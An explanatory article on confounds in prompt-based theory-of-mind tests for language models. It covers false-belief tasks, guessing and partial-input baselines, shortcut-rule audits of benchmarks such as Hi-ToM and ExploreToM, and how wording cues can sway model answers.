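# Confounds in prompt-based tests of social cognition in language models, and how to isolate the ability under test

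## What these tests ask and what can confound them

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or intend, and to use this to predict or explain what they do. Someone who thinks "she'll look for her keys in the hall, because she doesn't know I moved them" is using it. The term comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Psychologists designed many of the later tests for young children. Researchers have recently given written versions of these tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next.

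The results have been hard to interpret. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved 75% of a set of such tasks, about as many as a six-year-old, while Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the stories made previously successful models fail. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compares the field to a game of "Whac-a-Model", in which new models keep appearing and researchers keep devising tests that they fail. Much of the difficulty comes from confounds, which are features of a test, other than the ability it is meant to measure, that change the score.

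### The false-belief task and its relatives

The best-known test is the false-belief task, in which a character holds an outdated or mistaken belief and the subject must answer from that belief and not from the facts. Its most famous version, the Sally-Anne task, comes from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*. They took over a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner and gave it to autistic children, with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome for comparison. Written out for a language model, it might look like this:

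> Sally and Anne are in the kitchen. Sally puts her marble in the basket and goes out for a walk. While she is away, Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in the box. Sally comes back and wants her marble.
>
> Where will Sally look for the marble first?
> (A) In the basket
> (B) In the box
>
> Answer with one letter.

The marble is in the box, so anyone who answers from the facts picks B. But Sally saw it go into the basket and missed the move, so she will look in the basket, and the right answer is A. Testers usually also ask where the marble really is, to detect subjects who picked the basket only because they had lost track of the story.

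Tests of social cognition cover more than beliefs. In a systematic review of tests for language models, Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) use a scheme from research on children up to the age of five. It has seven categories: beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and non-literal communication. The last category includes irony, white lies and the faux pas, where a speaker says something awkward or hurtful without realising it, such as insulting the curtains in front of the friend who chose them. Indirect requests are closely related. "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability, and Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, use it to show how the reading depends on what the speaker believes. If both people know that the handle is broken, and each knows that the other knows, it may be a real question.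 Hints work in a similar way. In an item from *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a student buys a half-price roast chicken during a bird flu outbreak, and the model has to work out that the woman behind him in the queue is warning him when she asks whether he has heard any news recently.

Researchers disagree about how far these wider tests measure theory of mind. *At the heart of human communication* treats the attribution of mental states as the reason theory of mind is relevant to non-literal language, but Hu and colleagues note that other researchers regard the two as separate abilities. A model that has seen "nice weather" said in the rain thousands of times may recognise sarcasm without inferring what the speaker thinks. Understanding irony is therefore weak evidence of the ability to reason about false beliefs, and vice versa.

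### From a story to a score

CogToM shows how researchers usually score models on such material. Tong and colleagues tell the model that it is a helpful assistant, give it a scenario, a question and four options, and ask for the letter of the best option in a fixed format, without an explanation. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to zero. Because a model may favour an option for its place in the list, they ask each question five times, with the options in four rotated orders and one extra shuffle, and average the results. The score is the share of answers that match a key settled by human experts.

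Other tests use yes-or-no questions, short answers, longer free text, unfinished sentences or games for several players, according to Sarıtaş and colleagues. Free text needs a scoring rule, which can introduce a confound. In *FANToM*, a benchmark of conversations that people leave and rejoin, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) convert the model's answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then check whether it is closer to what the absent character knows or to the full facts. Nonsense answers, such as a character's name repeated many times, could pass this check, so they also score word overlap. Testers can also avoid metalinguistic prompts, which ask for a judgement about language, by measuring the probability a model gives to "basket" and "box" as the next word instead of asking a question.

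CogToM also shows how large these static benchmarks (fixed sets of items with an agreed answer key) have become, with 8,513 items in Chinese and English covering 46 test designs. Tong and colleagues ran 22 models on it, released between July 2023 and late 2025. The oldest, such as the Llama-2 models, got 45% to 55% right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, passed 80%. On designs that earlier benchmarks already used, questions clustered at 90% to 100% accuracy averaged over all the models, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. Accuracy was much more spread out on the newly added designs.

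A large test can still have confounds. GPT-5.1, one of the models under test, wrote additional stories for 44 of the 46 designs from the research team's examples and drafted the answers. Two trained annotators then answered the questions independently, and another expert revised or discarded the doubtful ones, so the final key does not depend on GPT-5.1 alone. GPT-5.1 might still score higher on stories written in its own style, and the headline score would not reveal this.

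Items on which people disagree pose a similar problem. In one of the new designs, the model has to predict what someone will think an object is when they can use only one of the two senses needed to recognise it. The two annotators agreed on about 71% of the drafts, and the expert found defects in roughly 28%. Tong and colleagues repaired or dropped the defective ones. Even so, the models' average of around 50% on this design is harder to interpret than the same score would be on a design where all the annotators gave the same answer.

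### Right or wrong for the wrong reasons

A confound can raise or lower a score. Hu and colleagues give an example of one that raises it. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom after Anne has gone. A model that expects Anne to look in the kitchen may have kept track of what Anne saw. Or it may have learned from its training text that forks are usually in kitchens, in which case it would give the same answer even if Anne had watched Sally move the fork. The tester would then overestimate the model's ability, because its correct answer didn't depend on what Anne saw.

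A CogToM item about a die on a table shows how a confound can lower a score. Opposite faces of the die add up to seven, and the faces from one to six show a sun, a moon, a star, a cloud, an umbrella and a snowflake. The test-taker sees the sun and must say what Zhang Qiang, on the opposite side of the table, sees. The answer is the snowflake. To reach it, a model must match pictures to numbers, subtract from seven, and keep track of who stands where. A model that gets the subtraction wrong fails the item, even if it understands that people in different places see different things.

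Tong and colleagues report a median accuracy of only about 20% on the perception tests, which include this item, and interpret it as a failure to take another's perspective. They may be right, but blind guessing among four options would score 25%, so many models seem to have followed some wrong rule fairly consistently. The score does not distinguish a rule about other people's viewpoints from one about the geometry of tables and dice. Hu and colleagues use the term auxiliary demand for anything a test requires besides the target ability. They warn that tests designed to defeat shortcuts, the rules that yield right answers without the intended reasoning, tend to add more of these demands as they get more elaborate.

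One benchmark can produce both errors. A model that averages 75% may have passed some items because the wording happened to help and failed others because of arithmetic, and the average wouldn't show this. Both errors weaken construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists use the word "construct" because they can't observe theory of mind directly and have to infer it from answers. Consistent scores don't guarantee validity, since a model that always picks the first place a story mentions would get the same score every time it took the same test. Validity depends on whether the design has ruled out other explanations for the answers, and which explanations it needs to rule out depends on what the tester wants to claim.

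### Matching the answers or matching the computation

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement over language models comes from people using the same words for different claims. In their framing, a person maps an observed action $A$ to a view $M$ of the mental state behind it, using some computation $f$. A model maps a description of the same action to $M'$, using a computation $f'$. Saying that the model "has" theory of mind can mean that its answers match people's ($M = M'$), which is called behaviour-matching, or that it reaches them the way people do ($f = f'$), which is called computation-matching. Some researchers make the stronger claim that the shared computation is a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, which the reasoner applies in reverse to infer the belief from the action.

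Their analogy is multiplication. A program with a lookup table can multiply if that means giving the right products, but not if it means having learned the procedure. Each time the program fails, an engineer can add the missing pair of numbers to the table, which raises the score but doesn't change the method. Hu and colleagues worry that something similar happens in what they call "training away", when developers update commercial models on the very test items that exposed a weakness.

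In the mirror test, researchers put a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal, place the subject in front of a mirror, and conclude that it recognises itself if it reaches for its own forehead. An engineer could make a robot pass by programming it to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. That pass would not show that the robot recognises itself, nor would it make the test worthless for children. Kosinski presented roughly this choice for language models: either they have theory of mind, or the classic tests never measured it. The robot example shows a third possibility, that a test can measure an ability in children even if a machine can pass without it. What a pass is evidence for depends partly on what else could have produced it, and the possible causes differ for a robot, a four-year-old and a program trained on a large part of the internet.

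Each claim needs its own evidence. To claim only that a model matches human answers, researchers have to sample the situations they care about and measure people on the same items. They don't have to show how the model produces its answers, so a shortcut undermines the claim only if it works on the test set but fails in some of those situations. To support a claim about the model's computation, they need test cases in which different computations would give different answers. Hu and colleagues point to AGENT, a benchmark for AI systems more generally, which can test whether a model applies the principle of saving effort when the surface details change. Researchers can train a model on scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, then test it on scenes where the character can go through a hole in a barrier.

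They favour the claim about computation, since nobody will ever list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. That seems right for science, but a company about to release a chatbot for people in distress may reasonably care more about how the chatbot behaves than about whether its computation resembles ours.

Fitting rival accounts to a series of choices can also provide evidence about computation. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. In one of its games, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds. A computer plays the employer, who chooses whether to inspect and adapts to what the player seems to expect. GPT-5 (August 2025 version) earned about as much as the human players, which could be enough for a tester interested only in whether the behaviour matches.

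Sohail and colleagues then compared accounts of the player's reasoning to see which best predicted the choices. In the simplest account, the player ignores earlier rounds. In another, the player learns which choice pays without modeling the opponent. In a third, the player tracks what the opponent tends to do, and in the most elaborate, the player also anticipates how its own moves will influence the opponent. The most elaborate account fitted the human players best. A good fit shows only that an account did better than the others compared, but a tester can learn more from it than from the earnings.

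Judging by earnings alone would have been misleading in at least one case. When Sohail and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were right less often than a coin toss would have been. The higher payoff therefore did not come from more accurate guesses about the other player.

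### Non-merging and mentalizing

Whichever claim a tester makes, the test items must require reasoning about a mind. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic tests used in research on people and concluded that most do not require participants to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require them to represent any mental state. They propose two criteria for a test that does require representing another person's mental state.

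The non-merging criterion is that the other's mental state must differ from the respondent's own. In Kim and colleagues' example, you and your friend both believe that the TV remote is on the sofa. If you say that your friend believes it is there, nobody can tell whose belief you reported. The mentalizing criterion is that no simpler process can explain success. In another of their examples, you can tell that someone is happy because they are laughing, but this is closer to recognising a visual pattern than to reasoning about a mind.

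According to the summary of the analysis in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, false-belief tasks meet these criteria, as do the Strange Stories, short tales about lies, jokes and sarcasm. The popular Reading the Mind in the Eyes test fails because recognising and sorting expressions would be enough to answer correctly. In practice, researchers meet the mentalizing criterion by adding controls. For example, the gaze-following experiments in *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* include a control object with a plainly non-biological shape, to check whether participants were merely responding to a change of direction.

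The non-merging criterion is harder to apply to language models than to children. A child watching the puppet show has her own viewpoint, which differs from Sally's because the child stayed in the room when Sally left. A model is not present in the scene and receives the whole text at once, including everything that happened while Sally was out.

Kim and colleagues think the test works because the model is an "omniscient observer", so it has information that a character who missed something lacks. In one of their conversations, Kailey goes to get a coffee while the others talk about Linda's golden retriever. If asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, a model that merges its own information with Kailey's will answer "golden retriever", although Kailey has no idea. Lombardi and Lenci apply the same criterion but see the model's access to the entire conversation as a problem, because it makes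 it hard to tell whether an answer reflects the character's belief or the model's own information.

Which of them is right depends on the item. Where the character's belief differs from the facts, as with Kailey, an answer taken straight from the facts is wrong, so full access cannot by itself explain a correct one. Where the belief matches the facts, full access can explain a correct answer. For example, if the question is what breed Linda thinks her own dog is, the model can copy the answer from the text. Such questions are still useful for detecting a model that always answers "she doesn't know", but they should earn no credit on their own, and a benchmark that averages them in with the rest will give too high a score to a model that merges. Items can also separate the character's knowledge from the reader's without a false belief. If Sally has looked inside a closed box and the story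 never mentions what she found, the right answer is that Sally knows what is inside and the reader does not.

Sorting the items solves only part of the problem. The Sally-Anne prompt states the marble's first location, its present location, and that Sally went out. A model can answer "basket" by picking whichever place the text mentions first, without keeping two views apart. The item therefore nominally meets the non-merging criterion but fails the mentalizing one.

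Lombardi and Lenci propose giving each character a separate memory and querying the model separately for each. This stops information from leaking between characters, but a model that receives only what Sally knows can answer "basket" just by reporting where the marble seems to be, which is the same problem as in the TV remote example. Separate memories help when the question is about someone whose knowledge differs from that of the character the model is playing. For example, the model might play a listener who knows the window handle is broken and must work out what a speaker who doesn't know this is asking for.

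### Rival explanations for a right answer

Developmental psychologists have long dealt with this sort of problem by adding a second task that is like the first but doesn't require reasoning about anyone's thoughts. Autistic children who failed the Sally-Anne task might have had trouble with difficult tasks in general. So in 1990, as The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* recounts, Debbie Zaitchik introduced an equally hard version that uses a photograph. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in its first place, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture.

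The same approach works for a model's successes. The tester writes down what else could have produced the right answer, then looks for a case where that explanation and theory of mind predict different results. A lower score on an altered version is evidence against theory of mind only if the alteration hasn't made the item harder in some unrelated way.

| What else could produce the right answer | What would separate it from theory of mind |
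|---|---|
| The model met the story, or a close copy, in training | New stories with the same structure and difficulty; a large drop points to memory |
| It answers from what is usual, such as forks being in kitchens | The same story with the two places swapped, so that the right answer is the unusual place |
| It picks the place the story names first | A true-belief control, in which Sally watches the move and the right answer flips to the box |
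| It answers from the facts, which happen to match the character's belief | Separate scores for items where belief and fact differ |
| It favours a certain letter or position among the options | The same item with the options in several orders |
| The story gives the answer away, as in "Carlos did not see this" | The same events without that sentence |
| It keeps track of any outdated record, mental or not | A photograph version of equal difficulty; equal success leaves this explanation standing |

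## Checking test items for shortcuts

A tester can check for many of these rival explanations before giving the test to any model, using only the items and their answer key. If a rule that ignores what the characters know gets most answers right, a high score on the same items is weak evidence of theory of mind. A sensible first check is the score expected from guessing, which takes minutes to compute, followed by prompts with part of the item missing and short rules written as code.

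### What guessing would score

Guessing at random among $K$ options gets $1/K$ of the answers right on average. The majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer in the key, can be much higher. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, point out a case in ExploreToM, a benchmark that uses a search program to build stories meant to be hard for a chosen model. The right answer is "yes" for 22% of all its questions and "no" for only 4%, so always saying "yes" would get about 85% of the yes-or-no questions right. A majority baseline for the whole benchmark would hide this, because only about a quarter of the questions are yes-or-no. Testers should therefore compute a separate baseline for each type of question.

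The nominal chance level can also be too low. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of stories in which five characters enter a room, may move an object from one container to another, and leave one by one. The questions run from order zero (where is the pear really?) to order four (where does Ann think Ben thinks Carl thinks Dora thinks it is?), with fifteen containers to choose from. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which uses this benchmark, gives chance as about 6.7%. But in one item that He and colleagues print in full, the story mentions only three of the fifteen containers, so guessing among those three would be right a third of the time.

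### Answering with part of the item missing

A partial-input baseline is the score a model gets when the tester removes information the model should need. The method comes from work on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), a simple text classifier did well when given only the hypotheses. The people who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as adding "not" when they needed a contradiction, and the classifier learned these patterns.

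Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, adapted the idea to prompts. They gave four openly available models, including LLaMA-2, only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks, without the questions. Each prompt began with five to 25 solved examples in the same format. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 chose the right answer from four options 58.5% of the time. HellaSwag was the only one of the three benchmarks in which people had written the right answers and a model the wrong ones. A tester who writes the right answers by hand and asks a chatbot for the wrong ones risks the same problem.

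A model that scores well when shown only the answer options may have worked out the question from them, rather than relied on stylistic cues that give the answer away. Balepur and colleagues prompted LLaMA-2 to infer the question from the options on science items. They found 43 cases where it inferred a question that one of the options could answer and used it to choose the right option. In 42% of these, the inferred question meant the same as the original.

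This matters less in a false-belief test, since anyone who sees "basket" and "box" can guess the question. But the options shouldn't reveal who saw what, so a more informative check keeps the question and removes the story. If a model still answers most items correctly, ordinary expectations are enough to pass. For example, it might correctly guess that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen, where she left it, because forks are usually kept there.

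A low partial-input score does not rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts need both parts of an item. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a classifier reached 70.1% on hypotheses alone. With a single word from the premise added, it reached 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the items that had seemed free of shortcuts. The first-place rule that solves the Sally-Anne task also needs both parts, so a test that leaves out the story cannot detect it.

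### Scoring rules that ignore minds

To find such shortcuts, the tester has to write down candidate rules and score them like any other test-taker. The obvious ones take a few lines of code each, for example choosing the first place mentioned, the last place mentioned or the longest option. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, added a language model as a second source of ideas. They began with a small labelled sample that covered the different question types, orders of belief and answers roughly evenly. They showed it to the model, asked it to list possible shortcuts, and turned each suggestion into a fixed rule $h$ that takes an item $x$ and returns an answer. They then scored the rule on $n$ separate items that had played no part in suggesting it:

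$$A(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)=y_i\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer to item $i$, and the bracketed term counts 1 when the rule gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The comparison is with $A_0 = \max(1/K, A_{\text{majority}})$, the better of chance and the majority baseline. The rule counts as a plausible shortcut if

$$A(h) - A_0 \geq 0.2$$

and a binomial test gives $p < 0.05$, meaning that a rule no better than the baseline would do this well less than one time in twenty. Zhong and colleagues repeated the whole search three times.

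Testing the rule on separate items matters because a language model can always find some pattern in a small sample. The number of separate items matters too. If the answer key is split evenly between two options, a rule that gets 14 out of 20 right is 0.2 above chance, but its $p$ is about 0.058, so it fails. A rule that gets 21 out of 30 right has the same margin and passes. By 100 items, the 0.2 margin is the stricter condition, since a worthless rule would get at least 70 right only about four times in 100,000. False alarms are then rare, but a rule that beats chance by 0.15 goes undetected.

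The 20-point margin also fails when the answer key is lopsided. If 85% of the yes-or-no answers are "yes", a rule would need 105% accuracy to count as a shortcut, so no rule can be flagged. A lopsided key is itself a serious fault, and the tester has to notice it from the baseline.

Zhong and colleagues also used a lexical score, which needs no one to think of a rule. It measures how much surface features, such as the length of an option or its word overlap with the story, reveal about the right answer. For $m$ features $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ and the right answer $Y$, it is

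$$S_{\text{lex}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{I(Z_j;Y)}{H(Y)}, \qquad I(Z_j;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z_j)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before the feature is known, which in bits is $-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$. $H(Y\mid Z_j)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the feature is known, and the mutual information $I(Z_j;Y)$ is the difference between the two. The ratio $I(Z_j;Y)/H(Y)$ runs from 0, when the feature gives no information about the answer, to 1, when it determines the answer. Zhong and colleagues flag a dataset when the average ratio reaches 0.15.

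An invented example shows why testers need both checks. Suppose a test has 100 two-option items, and the right answer is A in half of them and B in the other half. The longer option is also A in half of the items. It is right in 80 items, and the 20 exceptions are split evenly between A and B. The rule "choose the longer option" scores 0.80 against a baseline of 0.50. Its margin of 0.30 is well over the threshold, and $p$ is below one in a hundred million.

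For the lexical score, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Once we know which option is longer, the remaining uncertainty is $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72$ bits, so the normalised information is about 0.28. If the tester also measured four uninformative features, the average is $0.28/5 \approx 0.056$, and the dataset passes. With five features, a single informative one would have to match the answer key in about 96 of 100 items for the dataset to be flagged. Anyone who uses the lexical score should look at the separate values as well as the average.

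### Eight benchmarks under audit

Zhong and colleagues ran their audit on eight benchmarks and flagged four. On these four, the rules scored more than ten points higher than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Benchmark | Material | Flagged | Rules found and their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | stories | yes | Name the only or most prominent room; otherwise name the last container, or the first if the question is about the beginning: 91% |
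| FANToM | conversations | yes | Say "yes" if the person's name appears in the relevant excerpt; reject any option containing "does not provide": 86% of the items covered |
| ToMi | stories | yes | Last container for "really" or "now", first container for "beginning": 75% |
| Hi-ToM | stories | yes | The object's place when the outermost agent leaves: 95% |
| OpenToM | stories | no | |
| ToMATO | conversations | no | |
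| MMToM | video and text | no | |
| MuMA-ToM | video and text | no | |

These figures depend on both how many items a rule covers and how often it is right. In ExploreToM, the room rule applies to 58% of the questions and is right on 98% of those, while the last-container rule is right on 72% of the remaining questions. Together, the two rules give the right answer to 87% of all questions, and the rule about beginnings adds the rest.

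Both ToMi rules work on questions about where an object is, such as "Where is the apple really?" The last container is the right answer to that question because the apple is there. The rules' scores therefore show that ToMi's overall average is a poor measure of theory of mind, but they don't show that its belief questions have a shortcut. A tester can audit the belief questions on their own and report them separately.

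Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions about where an object is, or where a character believes it is, are prone to shortcuts when a program or a language model wrote the stories, and that questions about intentions are more robust. This is plausible, because it is easier to track an object through a story with a simple rule than to infer what someone wants. But the audit covered only eight benchmarks, and OpenToM passed even though it also asks about locations.

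### How ToMi and Hi-ToM acquired shortcuts

The people who made both sets were trying to remove earlier shortcuts. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) had already reported a worrying result, in which one neural network went from 5.1% to 97.5% on a false-belief question when its memory had room for at most two tasks. Such a small change in storage is unlikely to have given it an understanding of belief.

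*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduced ToMi in response. A single program generates all the stories, so that a false-belief story can't be identified by its template. The program shuffles the order in which characters move the object and leave, has a third character enter and leave, and inserts irrelevant sentences about who likes what. It also tracks every character's beliefs and discards surplus stories to leave equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories.

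This balanced the types of story, but each story still had only two containers. Yinghui He and colleagues saw that as a weakness and gave Hi-ToM's stories more than seven each on average. They spread the right answers fairly evenly through the stories, with 19% to 29% in each quarter, and let characters make false claims, so that the answer would not always be the object's first or last location. Three years later, Hi-ToM came out worst of the eight. In each case, the designers had removed the regularities they knew about but left others in place.

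The Hi-ToM rule scores 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions, which are supposed to be the hardest. Whether the rule is a shortcut depends on the question's order. For a first-order question such as "where does Ann think the pear is?", the rule gives the pear's location when Ann left. That is where she last saw it, and working out what someone last saw is a reasonable way to infer their belief. In a fourth-order question, the same rule ignores three of the four people whose beliefs the question involves.

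Hi-ToM's own assumptions help explain how such a short rule could do so well. Characters see everything until they leave and nothing afterwards. In a story with one round of moves and no false claims, Ann therefore thinks that Ben thinks the pear is where it was when the first of them left. If Ann left first, she has no reason to think his view has changed since. If Ben left first, she saw him go and knows he missed whatever came next. The same reasoning extends to any number of characters.

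He et al. draw the names in each question at random from the story's five characters. The exit that determines the answer is the first one in the story only a fifth of the time when the question names one character, but four-fifths of the time when it names four. Always answering with the pear's location when the first person leaves should therefore get at least 80% of such fourth-order questions right, and far fewer first-order ones.

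By the same reasoning, the rule as Zhong and colleagues word it should fail when Ben leaves before Ann and someone moves the pear between the two exits. The rule is also ambiguous when a character leaves more than once. In a Hi-ToM item that Lu and colleagues reprint, Oliver is the outermost agent and leaves the playroom three times. The tangerine is in the blue pantry at his first two exits and in the red drawer at his last, and the keyed answer is the blue pantry. The one-sentence description of the rule probably leaves something out, so anyone who wants to reproduce the 95% should start from the project's code.

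Testers should also check the answer key. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) describes mislabelled second-order questions in ToMi, as well as stories that never make clear which room a container is in. A model that reasons correctly loses marks on such items, and searching for shortcuts won't reveal these errors.

### What models learn from flagged items

Training a model on a benchmark can also show what it takes to answer the items correctly. Zhong and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, on ExploreToM and tested them on both ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. They tried supervised training on the right answers and two kinds of reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, with and without written reasoning. The three-billion-parameter model rose from 49.5% to over 93% on ExploreToM with every method, but fell from 38.5% to below 33% on Hi-ToM.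 The seven-billion-parameter model rose from 62.0% to between 94% and 96% on ExploreToM and fell from 43.6% to about 35% or less on Hi-ToM.

What the models learned from ExploreToM did not carry over. Hi-ToM is a strange choice for the second test, though, because it was one of the sets the audit flagged. A drop there might mean that the models reason worse, or that the last-container habit they learned from ExploreToM gives wrong answers on Hi-ToM. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues trained the larger model on OpenToM, which had passed the audit. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning then raised its score on ExploreToM from 62.0% to 71.0% and on ToMATO from 67.5% to 70.4%. This supports their view that cleaner items teach something more general, but they did not report Hi-ToM scores for this model, so the two experiments are not fully comparable.

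Independent evidence about Hi-ToM comes from *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025), which reports training the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Hi-ToM's first-, second- and third-order questions. Before training, the model did best on first-order questions. Afterwards it scored 73.3% on first-order, 77.5% on second-order and 86.7% on third-order questions, and 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen. Its score on OpenToM barely changed, from 59.2% to 59.9%. The rise in accuracy from first to fourth order suggests that the model learned something like the early-exit rule, which should make four levels easier than one, because a model that followed nested beliefs should find four levels harder.

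Sarangi and Salam found the same narrowness with FANToM. After training on its yes-or-no belief questions, the model got 91.5% of them right. When they asked it to list everyone who knew a given fact, which requires the same information about the same kind of conversation, it scored 40.9%, slightly lower than before training.

Lu and colleagues report more mixed results. They trained models on a blend of Hi-ToM-style and ExploreToM items. Even the smallest, with half a billion parameters, improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions, where GPT-4o scored 46.2%. It would be surprising if a model that small had learned to reason through four levels of nested beliefs. A slightly larger model's answers became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM accuracy nearly doubled.

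But a seven-billion-parameter model kept writing out who had seen what, and its reasoning helped another model. GPT-4o-mini got 30.5% of the fourth-order questions right without help and 77.3% when it could read this reasoning with the conclusion removed. So some models can learn to track beliefs even when a benchmark has a shortcut, but the score doesn't show which models have.

### Whether models use the shortcuts

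A model may not follow a rule even if the rule works on the benchmark. When He and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Hi-ToM in June 2023, it got between 58% and 60% right, much less than it would have by applying a rule that scores 95%. Its mistakes suggest that it tended to answer an easier question instead. Its fourth-order answer matched its first-order answer 59.8% of the time, although the two correct answers matched in only 22.2% of cases.

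Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested more directly whether models rely on shortcuts in the answer options. They took six sets of common-sense questions, one of them about social situations, and paired questions so that both had the same two options but different right answers. A model that ignores the question gets exactly one of each pair right. On the original questions, the 12 models they tested often beat chance when shown only the options. When the models also saw the questions, their ranking on the paired items was nearly the same as on the originals (Kendall's tau was about 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings).

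So no model owed its rank mainly to the answer options. Every model could still have gained a few points from the options, since the same gain for every model would leave the ranking unchanged. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about natural language inference.

A low score on a harder benchmark doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut on an easier one. *Social-R1* (2026) reports that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got 87% to 88% on one set of items but less than 61% on a harder set, where human experts got 87%. It attributes the gap to a "shortcut illusion". Shortcuts may well explain part of the gap, but the two sets contain different items, and the harder set may also require abilities other than social cognition.

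Zhong and colleagues accept the four flagged sets for evaluation and object only to training on them. Evaluating with these sets is reasonable for a model that has had no chance to learn the rules, but harder to defend for recent models, because the items are public and researchers now train models on them. A developer who reports a high Hi-ToM score in 2026 should also say whether the model trained on Hi-ToM or on stories from the same generator.

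A test can pass the audit and still contain shortcuts, because an audit finds only the rules that someone, or some model, thought to try. Zhong and colleagues say they may have missed some, and one of their later experiments suggests that they did. They flipped the right answers to OpenToM questions by making small edits to the stories, such as changing "like" to "dislike". After supervised training on OpenToM, the larger model's score fell from 83.1% to 66.0% with these edits. Some of the edits left the right answer unclear, which may explain part of the drop, but the model had probably also learned cues that the audit didn't test.

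When a tester finds a rule that works, the most useful remedy is to report the model's accuracy separately on the items the rule gets right and the items it gets wrong. A model that only follows the rule will fail nearly all the items the rule gets wrong. This works as long as there are enough of those items. Hi-ToM has 600 questions, so a rule that gets 95% of them right leaves about 30. A rule that gets 99% of its 240 third- and fourth-order questions right leaves two or three, which is too few to tell whether the model is reasoning or following the rule, so the tester has to write new items.

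## Cues in the wording of stories and questions

Test items can pass a search for shortcuts and still be worded in a way that favors one answer. For example, in a story where Sean leaves a book in a box and Anna later moves it to a basket, the tester can end with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the" and let the model supply the last word. Sean knows the same things in both versions, but many models are far more likely to answer "box", where he left the book, after the "thinks" ending than after the "goes to get" ending.

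If every question in a test uses "thinks", this push raises the score on false-belief items, and a tester could mistake the higher score for evidence that the model understands what Sean saw. The same push lowers the score on true-belief items, in which Sean watches Anna move the book.

### What changes when a scene becomes a text

Part of the problem arose when researchers turned puppet plays into written stories. Hu and colleagues point out that a child watching a play sees the events directly, while a reader learns of them from a writer. Readers expect writers to mention things for a reason, so they look for meaning in the choice of words and details. People also seldom write down ordinary events, so a model trained on text may treat a common event as unlikely.

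Hu and colleagues take their examples from the unexpected-contents task, a false-belief test about a container with a misleading label. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If she can't see inside, she should expect chocolate. If the bag is transparent plastic, she should expect popcorn. Hu and colleagues then add to the transparent version that Sam doesn't already know what is inside and can't smell or taste it. These details would add nothing if the scene were acted out, since everyone knows you can't taste popcorn through plastic, but in a written story they make a cooperative reader wonder why the writer included them. One sensible guess is that Sam has only the label to go on, which leads to the wrong answer that she expects chocolate.

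In another story, a hard drive contains audio files but is labeled "video files". An engineer finds it, and her boss tells her that it contains audio and that she should ignore the label. She then reads the label. According to the answer key, she believes her boss. But the story introduces the label with "yet, confusingly", which suggests that somebody will be confused. A model that follows this hint answers "video" and is marked wrong, even if it can work out what a person believes after hearing from a trusted source.

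These are arguments, and Hu and colleagues did not measure how much the extra details or the word "confusingly" change a model's answers. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) offers some evidence about another possible cause of errors, the word "transparent". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered correctly only 22% and 20% of the time when the story called the container transparent, and 19% and 20% when it said "see-through". A clause saying that anyone could see inside made no real difference either. So an unfamiliar adjective probably did not cause the errors. "Yet, confusingly" could be tested the same way, by deleting only those two words and comparing the answers.

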